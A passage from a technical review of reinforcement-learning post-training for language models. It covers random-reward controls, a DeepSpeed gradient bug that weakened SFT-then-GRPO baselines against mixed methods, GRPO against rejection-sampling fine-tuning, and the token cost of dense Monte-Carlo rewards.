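|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8% | +30.2 | +16.7 | +14.5 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5% | +6.1 | −5.7 | −1.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | strong | 27.2% | +55.2 | +26.4 | +10.0 |
| Llama, Operation | strong | 60.4% | +15.6 | +8.8 | +8.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | weak | 1.5% | +41.1 | +8.7 | 0.0 |
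| Llama, SynLogic | weak | 0.8% | +20.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Neither model could complete any of the truncated Operation problems word for word, yet both gained from random rewards on them. Wu and colleagues concluded that a strong match between model and task is enough for these gains, even without memorisation. Most of the results fit their prediction, but Qwen's gain of 8.7 points on SynLogic does not.

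Their starting scores have the same problem as those in the audit. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 64.6% on MATH-500, well above the starting score of 40.8%. After training with random rewards, the model reached 57.5%, still below 64.6%. The correct reward took it clearly above 64.6%, but so did two signals from the model itself, rewarding its majority answer (69.4%) and training it to be more certain of its own responses (70.8%). The Operation result may have a similar weakness. A model with a high pass@k and a low score on single answers may need better reasoning, or it may only need to present its answers more reliably. Testing it with a few solved examples in the prompt would help distinguish these cases.

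Wu and colleagues also showed that testing on a familiar task can hide large differences between training signals. They compared ordinary training of Qwen with versions that learned only from correct answers or only from incorrect ones. The three scored 71.0%, 70.3% and 68.7% respectively on MATH-500, but 42.6%, 24.8% and 1.5% on SynLogic.

### Controls for a new reward

Scoring the starting model too low doesn't change the difference between two methods that both start from it. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points whichever starting score is used. But the low score does affect how to interpret that difference, because if most of the available gain comes from finishing responses and putting answers where the scoring software can find them, a new reward may beat GRPO's usual one because the model learns those habits faster with it.

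The first safeguard is to evaluate the starting model as carefully as the trained ones. This means choosing its prompt, temperature and response limit on separate development problems, and scoring every model's responses with an extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer. Choosing the prompt on the test problems would overstate the starting score, especially for a model that can gain 19 points from placeholder text.

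Adding a few solved examples to the prompt takes almost no work, so the comparison should include such a prompt. Chandak and colleagues concede that it is not entirely fair to compare a starting model given examples with a trained model given none. Testing both models with and without examples solves this. If the trained model leads only when neither is given examples, the training has mainly done what a better prompt could do.

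Two further training runs show how much of a gain depends on the information in the reward. A format-only run measures what the model gains from learning to present an answer. A random-reward run, with the same optimiser and number of updates, measures what the optimiser does without useful feedback. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen, correct rewards beat random ones by 13.5 points on MATH-500 and 32.4 on SynLogic, so SynLogic leaves far more room to show that a new reward is better.

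Researchers should run the controls on at least two model families, because a habit that helps Qwen may be absent or harmful in Llama. Testing on problems written after the models' training data ended reduces the risk of memorisation. Each 7B run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so running both controls with three seeds each would take about six days per starting model on the same hardware.

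## Mixed training methods against SFT followed by GRPO: a bug in the baseline

Better scoring can recover points that a model lost because of its prompt or answer format, but it can't make up for bugs in the software that trained the model. In 2025 several teams reported that mixing expert solutions into reinforcement learning worked better than the standard pipeline of SFT followed by GRPO. In April 2026 Alexis Limozin and colleagues showed that two software bugs had weakened the SFT stage. After they fixed the bugs, the standard pipeline scored higher on mathematics than all five mixed methods they examined.

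### One training process instead of two

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every rollout fails. Developers therefore often begin with SFT on solutions from a stronger model, so that the policy can already solve some of the problems when GRPO starts. Mixed-policy methods instead use these solutions and the policy's own rollouts in a single training process.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, LUFFY. It puts one solution from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, into each GRPO group alongside seven of the policy's own rollouts. LUFFY computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the expert solution is correct and all seven rollouts fail, the expert solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each rollout gets −0.125, so the policy mostly imitates the expert.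 If six of the seven rollouts also succeed, the expert solution gets +0.125, the same as each successful rollout, and the failed rollout gets −0.875.

LUFFY also gives more weight to expert tokens that have a low probability under the policy. In the objective, it replaces a token's probability $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$, which multiplies that token's gradient by $0.1/(p+0.1)^2$. The multiplier is about 8.3 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.9. Without this change, training mainly reinforced the expert tokens that already had a high probability.

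ReLIFT, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, alternates between separate GRPO and SFT updates. It runs GRPO and stores an expert solution whenever all the rollouts for a problem fail. Once it has stored enough solutions for a batch, it takes one SFT step on them and returns to GRPO.

Both teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and both reported a lead of about two points over the two-stage pipeline:

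| Paper | SFT | GRPO | SFT then GRPO | Mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY, six mathematics benchmarks | 44.1 | 45.5 | 48.2 | 50.1 |
| ReLIFT, five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro | 49.0 | 46.9 | 50.7 and 50.8 | 52.6 |

These comparisons looked careful. LUFFY used 59% of the two-stage pipeline's GPU time, and a longer run with equal GPU time scored 50.4. Ma and colleagues' second two-stage score comes from a version that used 8,640 expert solutions, the same number as ReLIFT.

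### A bug that discarded most of the gradients

A large batch of long solutions doesn't fit into GPU memory, so training software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the parameters once. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can also save GPU memory by moving the optimiser's data to main memory. When that option was on, a bug caused DeepSpeed to copy only the first micro-batch's gradient to main memory and drop the rest.

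Suppose eight GPUs each process one solution at a time. A batch of 64 takes eight rounds, but because of the bug, the update uses only the eight solutions from the first round. The software still computes the other 56 gradients, so training takes as long as it should, and no error message appears. The resulting gradient is too small and too noisy. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients and so largely corrects their size, but it can't recover the information in the 56 discarded gradients.

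An earlier attempt to fix the same part of the code, DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, introduced the bug. According to Limozin's later fix, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, a comment on the earlier change had already pointed out the problem. By then, TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, three popular fine-tuning frameworks built on DeepSpeed, had inherited it.

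### A bug that gave short batches too much weight

The second bug was in OpenRLHF, which computed the average loss per token on each GPU and then averaged those averages. Suppose that one GPU has a batch of 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The correct loss over all 1,000 tokens is

$$\frac{100\times 2.0+900\times 1.0}{1000}=1.1$$

OpenRLHF would instead compute $(2.0+1.0)/2=1.5$. Each token in the short batch would then influence the update nine times as much as a token in the long one. Expert solutions vary greatly in length, so the error can recur throughout training.

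The fix adds up the token losses on each GPU, divides by the total number of tokens on all GPUs, and multiplies by the number of GPUs. In the example, the losses on the two GPUs would be 0.4 and 1.8. The software averages gradients across GPUs, and the average of these two losses is 1.1, the correct value.

### How much each repair helped

Limozin and colleagues trained the SFT model with each combination of the bugs. The scores are averages over the same six benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used:

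| | Average of batch averages | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first gradient used | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| All gradients used | 53.4 | 54.0 |

Fixing the gradient bug added about 5 points, and fixing the loss added less than 1. The second effect is so small that one training run per version would be weak evidence for it, although its direction is the same in both rows. Training with verl, a framework that did not have these bugs, gave an average of 53.9 on the same benchmarks, compared with 54.0 with the bugs fixed.

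Ma and colleagues published an SFT score of 49.0, which is close to the score with both bugs. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the gradient bug affected their result, but not proof, because they used Llama-Factory and have not released the exact configuration. Yan and colleagues trained their SFT model in OpenRLHF, and it averages 44.4 on these benchmarks, almost 4 points below the score with both bugs. Something else in its training or evaluation probably lowered that score further.

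Even when the software works correctly, poor settings can weaken a baseline, as with untuned PPO. *SRFT* describes a mixed method of the same name that combines SFT and reinforcement learning, weighting them by the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across possible next tokens. The paper's SFT baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers did. Limozin and colleagues found that these settings lowered the baseline's score by 5.5 points, nearly as much as the 5.7 points from both bugs together.

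### The corrected comparison

With the corrected SFT model as its starting point, GRPO reached 57.0 on mathematics, 3.8 points above SRFT, the best mixed method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | Qwen, six mathematics benchmarks | Qwen, three other benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B, five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT then GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

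Almost all of the improvement over the older baseline came from the SFT stage. The two-stage score rose by 8.8 points, from the 48.2 that Yan and colleagues reported to 57.0, and the SFT models differed by 8.1 points before GRPO. GRPO added 4.1 points in the older experiment and 4.8 in the new one. These similar gains suggest that Limozin and colleagues got little unfair advantage from using an improved version of GRPO, which has a looser limit on probability increases.

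Extra computation doesn't explain the lead of SFT followed by GRPO. By the team's count, the full pipeline with 500 GRPO steps does use more, at roughly $14\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with about $6.7\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.8\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. But a shorter version with 50 GRPO steps and a learning rate five times higher used only $3.6\times10^{19}$ and still scored 55.6 on mathematics.

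The gap was much larger on Llama 3.1 8B. The best mixed method was HPT, which uses SFT when every rollout for a problem fails and GRPO otherwise. It scored 21.5, which is 22.2 points behind the two-stage pipeline and 12.4 behind SFT alone. Before this training, Llama is much weaker at mathematics than Qwen2.5-Math, so a mixed method has few successful rollouts to learn from. After SFT, the policy earned about 60% of the possible reward when GRPO began, while LUFFY and ReLIFT stayed below 30% for all 500 steps.

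The evidence for these large gaps is incomplete. The reproductions used a single seed. The Llama scores for SRFT, HPT and a third method came from their original papers, which used a different prompt template. Yan and colleagues had also trained Llama with a simplified prompt, while the re-run used a longer one throughout. These differences could change the size of the Llama gap considerably, but only a shift of more than 22 points would reverse it.

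### Other evidence, for and against

Before the bug report, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) had found the two-stage pipeline stronger than mixed training in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. On Qwen2.5-7B the pipeline reached 78.1, while they estimated that LUFFY would level off at 72.7 however long it trained. However, SFT had up to 889,000 expert solutions and LUFFY had about 37,000 problems, so the difference in data could explain the lead. That explanation is less likely for Llama 3.2 3B, where SFT on only 1,000 solutions followed by reinforcement learning scored 25.0, compared with 8.5 for LUFFY and 12.2 for HPT.

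Ding and colleagues also found that LUFFY and HPT learned efficiently on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but SRFT was unstable. They ran SRFT in HPT's code. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that SRFT training constantly collapsed in that code, so the instability may come from the code rather than the method. The same paper suggests that a cautious learning rate may have held back SRFT's official model.

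SRFT keeps one clear advantage in the corrected results, scoring 62.5 on the three benchmarks outside mathematics, 2.6 points more than SFT followed by GRPO. The idea that mixing protects general abilities has some independent support. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes training in which each step makes an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update in parallel. This preserved general abilities about as well as reinforcement learning alone, while every SFT-based recipe lost 5 to 8 points. The parallel training also improved pass@k but lowered pass@1.

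Mixed methods may still be useful when expert solutions are scarce. The corrected pipeline used about 46,000 expert solutions, so its results may not hold with the 8,640 that ReLIFT used. Limozin and colleagues also did not test a mixed method that starts from a properly trained SFT model, which they note might bring further gains.

The teams behind the mixed methods do not appear to have replied directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), one of whom has the same name as SRFT's first author, come closest in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They cite the corrected results and accept that carefully controlled SFT followed by reinforcement learning is a strong baseline.

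They also show that the baseline depends on when SFT stops. With a four-billion-parameter model, extending SFT from 2 epochs to 32 raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 15.2% to 15.8%, but reinforcement learning then improved the model less. The SFT checkpoint with the best score may therefore be a poor starting point for GRPO.

### How to find this kind of bug

The bugs affected only the SFT baseline because Yan and colleagues trained it in OpenRLHF and trained LUFFY in verl. If both had been trained with the same faulty code, both would probably have lost points, and the comparison would have been less misleading. Checking the reported settings would not have revealed the problem, because Yan and colleagues used the same SFT settings as Limozin and colleagues: a batch size of 64, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and three epochs. Their SFT model still scored 8.1 points lower.

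Training the baseline again in a second framework would have exposed the difference, provided the two frameworks didn't share the relevant code. TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory can all use DeepSpeed, so they could all have produced the same wrong result. The DeepSpeed fix was checked against verl, which used PyTorch's own training system, and against DeepSpeed without the memory-saving option. An extra SFT run also takes fairly little compute. SFT took Ma and colleagues 8 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 52 hours for ReLIFT.

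Comparing published scores is another way to check a baseline. On the benchmarks that both papers used, the two SFT baselines averaged 44.4 and 49.0, although they had the same base model and nearly the same data. That difference was a reason to investigate. Agreement would have been less informative, because a team with both bugs would have scored 48.3 and could have taken the published 49.0 as confirmation.

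Researchers can test the gradients directly without a full training run. They can run the same batch through a tiny model once as a whole and once in micro-batches, then compare the two updates, which should be equal apart from rounding. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) used a toy model to help confirm a similar bug in a robotics program, which loaded 512 samples for each update but learned from only the last 128. A bug in DeepSpeed also skipped part of the gradient, and users could see it when changing only the micro-batch size made the loss curves drift apart.

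## GRPO against fine-tuning on filtered samples: what to hold equal

The SFT stage in the previous comparison trained the model on solutions from a stronger model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) doesn't need a stronger model, because it trains the model on its own responses that a verifier accepts. GRPO can use the same prompts and verifier, so comparing the two methods tests whether reinforcement learning adds anything beyond finding correct answers to learn from. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found GRPO 8 to 11 points ahead of RFT, while several studies from 2025 had found that the two performed about equally.

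### One round of filtering or many

The simplest form of RFT draws all its samples from the starting model, while iterated forms sample again from the improved model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes two iterated forms. STaR takes one response per problem and retrains the original model in each round, while RAFT draws several responses per problem and keeps training the current model.

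In theory, resampling frequency matters because RFT departs further from reinforcement learning as its samples get older. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, wrong responses contribute nothing to the plain policy gradient, which uses the reward itself as the advantage. One step of imitating fresh correct responses therefore has the same direction as a policy-gradient step, though its size may differ. GRPO's reference value makes wrong responses contribute too, without changing the average direction.

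GRPO also weights prompts differently from RFT because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. Suppose the policy solves one prompt in seven of eight attempts and another in one of eight. RFT keeps seven responses to the first prompt and one to the second, all with equal weight, so it learns mostly from prompts the model can already solve. GRPO gives each of the seven correct responses to the first prompt an advantage of 0.38 and the single correct response to the second 2.65, so the correct responses to each prompt have the same total weight.

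### A counting task with predictions fixed in advance

Chaudhry took the task from *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026). Each problem applies a series of operations to a range of integers, such as taking the numbers from 1 to 100, keeping the even ones, keeping those divisible by 3, and counting what remains (16). Bauer and colleagues had found that GRPO did as well with 100 problems of mixed difficulty as with 500 easy ones, although they ran only one seed per setting. Chaudhry asked whether another method would benefit from the same data.

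The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and both methods trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Chaudhry sampled eight responses to each problem to measure its difficulty, then built three prompt sets:

- Easy: 100 problems that the model solved at least six times out of eight.
- Mixed: 100 problems, about a third each easy, medium and hard.
- Curated: the 73 Mixed problems that the model solved between one and seven times, on which a GRPO group is likely to contain both successes and failures.

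Each method was trained on each set with three seeds. Before the first training run, Chaudhry recorded predictions and a rule for what would count as an effect. A difference had to exceed twice the pooled standard deviation between seeds on 300 test problems and have the same sign on 200 harder problems. One prediction was that RFT on the Curated set would recover most of GRPO's lead, which would mean GRPO's advantage came mainly from selecting useful prompts.

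Chaudhry also caught two faults that could have spoiled the comparison. The initial RFT runs did not train the model to end its responses, and the share of responses that hit the length limit on validation problems rose to 36%. Chaudhry fixed this and restarted the runs. Out of 49,600 responses, an early answer extractor had marked 3,326 correct ones as wrong because of their formatting.

### Which budgets to match

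The budgets per seed were:

| | Prompts | Rollouts sampled | Rollouts used | Training tokens | Update steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, Easy | 100 | 19,200 | 13,834 | 47.2M | 6,920 |
| GRPO, Easy | 100 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 12.4M | 300 |
| RFT, Mixed | 100 | 19,200 | 7,961 | 15.9M | 1,992 |
| GRPO, Mixed | 100 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 23.0M | 300 |
| RFT, Curated | 73 | 14,016 | 6,653 | 13.4M | 1,664 |
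| GRPO, Curated | 73 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 20.6M | 300 |

Both methods had the same prompts in every pair, and the same number of rollouts on the Easy and Mixed sets. Chaudhry deliberately left training tokens and update steps unequal, which seems right for this question. The verifier judges each rollout once, so equal rollouts give both methods the same amount of feedback, and the experiment compares how they use it.

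Matching the number of steps would have put RFT at a severe disadvantage. An RFT step uses 16 responses and a GRPO step uses 64, so 300 RFT steps would have covered only 60% of its Mixed samples once. In the actual runs, RFT made four passes through the Mixed samples and eight through the Easy ones. Matching training tokens would also have been artificial, because RFT gets value from good samples by repeating them.

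However, the same number of rollouts can take different amounts of computation. GRPO's rollouts on the Mixed set averaged about 1,200 tokens, while the correct responses that RFT imitated averaged about 500. A developer with fixed hardware would want a budget in generated tokens or GPU-hours instead.

The Curated pair was the only comparison of GRPO with RFT that Chaudhry registered. The plan called for identical sampling budgets, but GRPO sampled 37% more rollouts, which makes this pair the weakest of the three on this point. Chaudhry added the Easy and Mixed comparisons after seeing the test results, so they have less protection against selective reporting, but they show whether the lead holds with equal rollouts.

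### Tuning only the method expected to lose

The comparison tried three learning rates and three numbers of passes for RFT on each prompt set, 27 runs in all, but used a single recipe for GRPO, mostly copied from Bauer and colleagues. This imbalance makes GRPO's win more convincing, because tuning GRPO would probably have widened its lead. A win for RFT would have proved little, since the extra tuning could have explained it.

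A team that proposes a replacement for GRPO should give any extra tuning to GRPO. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), plain GRPO trailed a method that uses a critic to filter prompts, but came within half a point of it with a better learning rate.

The 27-run search could rule out terrible settings but not identify the best one. It compared settings on 100 validation problems, so each score had a standard error of almost 5 points, and the nine scores for each prompt set spanned only 8 to 10 points. The chosen Easy setting used the most passes allowed, and the chosen Curated setting used the lowest learning rate, so better settings may lie outside the range searched. The search also did not vary how many samples RFT kept per prompt, and only 595 of RFT's 7,961 Mixed samples came from hard problems.

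### GRPO's lead and its likely sources

The starting model solved 67.3% of the test problems at temperature 0. The trained models scored:

| Prompt set | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 | 4.8 to 12.1 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 | 4.8 to 13.7 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 6.7 to 15.1 |

The evidence that GRPO beat this version of RFT is strong. All three leads meet the registered rule, and they are similar whether or not GRPO had more rollouts. But RFT hardly improved on the starting model, so GRPO's lead is about as large as its whole gain. This version may therefore be a poor example of RFT, even after tuning.

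Most of GRPO's gain on the Mixed and Curated sets came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29.0% of these, the RFT models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the model trained with GRPO on the Mixed set 58.0%. This fits the difference in weighting, and keeping an equal number of samples per prompt might have helped RFT considerably.

Selecting prompts did not help RFT, which scored 2.7 points lower on the Curated set than on the Mixed set, contrary to the prediction. That doesn't show that selection hurts, because re-evaluating a model on a different machine could move its score by up to 2.3 points. The selection rule also suited RFT poorly. It removed 20 problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, but with 192 attempts at each problem, RFT had found correct answers to all but five of the Mixed problems. GRPO scored about the same on both sets. It already ignores groups with equal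 rewards, and on the Mixed set the share of such groups rose from under 30% early in training to more than 60% at the end.

Chaudhry then tested an iterated version of RFT on the Curated set, with three rounds of sampling from the latest model. It scored 70.1%, which recovers 3.2 of the 10.9 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 6.2. Fresher samples may explain that gain, but this version also used more training samples and update steps. The experiment can't show whether the other 7.7 points come from learning from failures, the prompt weighting, sampling 300 times instead of three, a learning rate five times higher, or the extra rollouts.

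Two control runs used GRPO on the Mixed set with rewards that ignored correctness. A random reward lowered the score to 47.7%, and a reward for giving an explicit final answer lowered it to 63.7%. With the correctness reward and the same seed, GRPO reached 78.7%. This gain clearly depended on the verifier, unlike the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Each control had only one seed, but the gaps of 31 and 15 points are far larger than the differences between seeds in the main runs.

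### Better at one attempt, level at 64

GRPO's lead depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw $n$ responses per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses chosen from the $n$ are all wrong. In the table, the second column gives accuracy for single responses sampled at temperature 1, and the last two columns cover only the first 100 test problems:

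| | Temperature 0 | One sample (pass@1) | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.3% | 42.5% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| RFT, Mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 84.9% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, Mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 91.5% | 96.3% |
| Iterated RFT, Curated | 70.1% | 58.5% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, Curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| Format reward | 63.7% | 60.3% | 82.7% | 94.0% |

On the Mixed set, GRPO leads RFT by 9.2 points at temperature 0 and by 22.7 points with one random sample, but has no lead with 64 samples. The relevant comparison depends on how the model will be used. Pass@1 matters if users see a single answer, but someone who generates 64 programs and keeps one that passes a set of tests has little reason to prefer GRPO here.

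The format reward raised pass@1 from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any version of RFT did, even though it scored wrong answers the same as correct ones. RFT's gain in pass@1 may therefore come mostly from better formatting.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls because a large k gives the model many attempts at problems it rarely solves. Suppose a model solves one problem in 60% of samples and another in 5%. Its average pass@1 is 32.5% and its average pass@64 is 98%. If training makes it always solve the first and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%.

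*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) drew attention to this pattern by showing that base models catch up with trained ones at large k. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proved that the pattern can be unavoidable. If each of a model's solution strategies is the only one that works on some problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The theorem assumes a fixed set of strategies, but a teacher can add new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combined reinforcement learning with teacher guidance on hard problems and improved both pass@1 and pass@256.

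Chaudhry's data are weak evidence on this debate. The starting model already solved 98 of the 100 problems within 64 attempts, leaving almost no room for improvement, and the difference of one or two problems from GRPO could be chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) used 3,000 new problems and up to 4,096 attempts. All four GRPO models fell behind their starting model at around 200 attempts, while an SFT model stayed ahead of it throughout. Claims that one method is better should therefore specify the number of attempts, and claims about large numbers of attempts need problems hard enough to leave room for a difference.

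### Answers that run out of tokens

Chaudhry limited responses to 4,352 tokens and scored any response that reached the limit as wrong. GRPO's responses grew longer, so the limit lowered its score more. After training on the Mixed set, the limit cut off 8.7% of GRPO's responses to the test problems, compared with 2.0% of RFT's.

In the worst case for GRPO, every truncated RFT response would have been correct and every truncated GRPO response would still have been wrong. RFT's Mixed score would then rise by 2.0 points, cutting GRPO's lead from 9.2 to 7.2. Under the same assumption, GRPO would lead by 6.0 points on the Easy set and 7.8 on the Curated set. GRPO therefore wins on the test problems whatever we assume about the truncated responses.

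On the 200 harder problems, the limit cut off 47.5% of GRPO's responses after Mixed training, so the bounds include zero and either method could be better. Chaudhry later doubled the limit for evaluation and retested the Curated models. GRPO's lead grew from 10.9 to 15.0 points on the test problems and from 3.0 to 11.5 on the harder ones. The original limit had hidden part of GRPO's advantage, which makes sense because Chaudhry had set it using the lengths of the starting model's correct responses.

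The cause of the longer responses is less clear. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, blame GRPO's practice of dividing each response's loss by its length. A wrong response of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a wrong response of 100 tokens, so training discourages long wrong responses less. But the responses still grew when Chaudhry used a version of the loss that doesn't divide by each response's length, so this bias can't be the whole explanation.

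Truncation can also make the trained model look better than it is. Yang compared DeepScaleR with its starting model on 1,000 problems at three token limits. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's responses and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and DeepScaleR never fell behind within 64 attempts. At 32,000 tokens, the limit cut off only 5.6% and 0.4%, and the starting model overtook DeepScaleR by a statistically significant margin. A fixed limit is reasonable if users will face the same one. Otherwise, each method's truncation rate and the worst-case bounds should appear next to the scores.

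### Why earlier studies found a smaller gap

The studies from 2025 usually resampled from the current policy throughout training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, compared the methods with the same data and software, using several runs of each on a 7B model. These are the scores for methods that train only on correct responses:

| Study and test | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
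|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B, three mathematics benchmarks | 56.1 | 56.3 | 0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7B, six mathematics benchmarks | 48.3 | 49.5 | 1.2 |
| Samineni and colleagues, 1.5B, GSM8K | 75.0 | 78.2 | 3.3 |
| Samineni and colleagues, 1.5B, Countdown | 53.6 | 71.4 | 17.9 |

The near-tie in the first row comes from RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clip to the filtered method. Plain RAFT scored 52.3, 4 points behind GRPO. Xiong and colleagues tuned every method and drew on about 860,000 problems, whereas Chaudhry's RFT made several passes over old samples from at most 100 problems. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, so a shorter experiment would have put it ahead, but its responses became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

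Learning from failures seems to matter more on some tasks than others. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, Samineni and colleagues raised the filtered method's score from 53.6% to 65.9% by also lowering the probability of wrong responses. But with a 0.5B model, training on correct responses alone beat GRPO, 44.0% to 37.7%. Chen and colleagues found a larger gap at 32B, where filtered fine-tuning scored 52.8 and DAPO scored 59.9. NFT, their supervised method that also learns from failures, scored 59.2.

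Some of the close results may come from low starting scores. Samineni and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct scored 0.07% on GSM8K before training, 82.4% after GRPO and 83.7% after their filtered method with failures included. An instruction-tuned mathematics model can almost certainly solve more than 0.07% of these problems, so most of both gains probably came from learning the expected answer format. Two methods can easily teach the format equally well even if one is better at teaching reasoning.

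Chaudhry's result is therefore compatible with the earlier ones. Training on correct samples drawn once from the starting model was not enough on the counting task, while training on fresh correct samples has often come close to GRPO on mathematics. The missing comparison is with a version of GRPO on the counting task that samples at all 300 steps and keeps the same weights for correct responses, but sets every negative advantage to zero. Any lead that GRPO kept over that version would come from training on incorrect responses.

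## Step-by-step rewards against plain GRPO: rankings reversed at equal compute

Rollouts were a natural budget for comparing GRPO with RFT because both methods learn from complete responses. But computing some new rewards takes many extra samples, so the result can depend on which budget the researchers hold equal. This is a particular problem for dense rewards, which score parts of a response as well as its final answer. Dense rewards are meant to fix a weakness of plain GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit and so penalises the good lines of a solution that goes wrong only at the end.

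In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Vikash Singh and colleagues tested dense rewards in 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models, with GRPO as the optimiser. On the model they studied most, Qwen2.5-1.5B, their main dense reward beat plain GRPO by 1.5 points when both made the same number of updates. But it trailed by 14.3 points when both generated the same number of tokens, and by 7.8 points when both trained for the same time.

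### Scoring a solution in six pieces

The main dense reward is a Monte-Carlo reward, which means that it estimates something by random sampling. Here it estimates how promising a partial solution is by having the policy finish it several times. For each rollout, the training software does the following:

1. It cuts the solution at five fixed positions, which gives six segments.
2. It has the current policy complete the solution four times from each cut.
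3. It takes the share of those continuations that reach the correct answer as the value of the partial solution.
4. It credits every token in a segment with the change in value across that segment, adds this to the rollout's GRPO advantage, and discards the continuations.

The table shows a hypothetical example of a wrong solution from a group where two of eight rollouts were correct, so its GRPO advantage is −0.58. The method assumes a value of 0.5 before the first segment.

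| Segment | Value at its start | Value at its end | Change | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1.33 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.83 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

Plain GRPO would give all six segments −0.58. The Monte-Carlo reward puts most of the penalty on the fourth, where the chance of success fell sharply.

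Getting this extra information requires generating many more tokens. Suppose that the cuts are evenly spaced and that responses run to the length limit, as most of the starting model's did. One continuation from each cut then adds 5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 2.5 full solutions' worth of text, so four from each cut add 10 for every solution the policy trains on. Only the verifier uses this added text, which makes up 10/11, or 91%, of all generated tokens. Singh and colleagues measured the same share.

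### Equal updates, equal tokens, equal hours

The token budget for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 12.25 million, counting everything the policy generated during training. Each update used eight rollouts for each of eight problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The scores are pass@1 on 200 held-out problems, and the ranges are 95% intervals:

| Held equal | Updates, Monte-Carlo reward | Updates, plain GRPO | Monte-Carlo reward minus GRPO |
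|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 50 | 50 | +1.5 points (1.0 to 2.1) |
| Training time | 50 | about 190 | −7.8 points (−8.8 to −6.8) |
| Generated tokens | 50 | 584 | −14.3 points (−16.0 to −12.7) |

The run with the Monte-Carlo reward is at the same stage in every row, and only GRPO's progress changes. One update with the Monte-Carlo reward improves the model slightly more than one GRPO update, but much less than four or twelve of them. In a repeat with twelve new seeds, both methods started at about 22%, and at the full token budget GRPO reached 41.2% and the Monte-Carlo reward reached 26.3%. At equal tokens, the Monte-Carlo reward also scored 8 to 10 points below GRPO on three Qwen3 models and on GSM8K, although those comparisons had only three seeds each.

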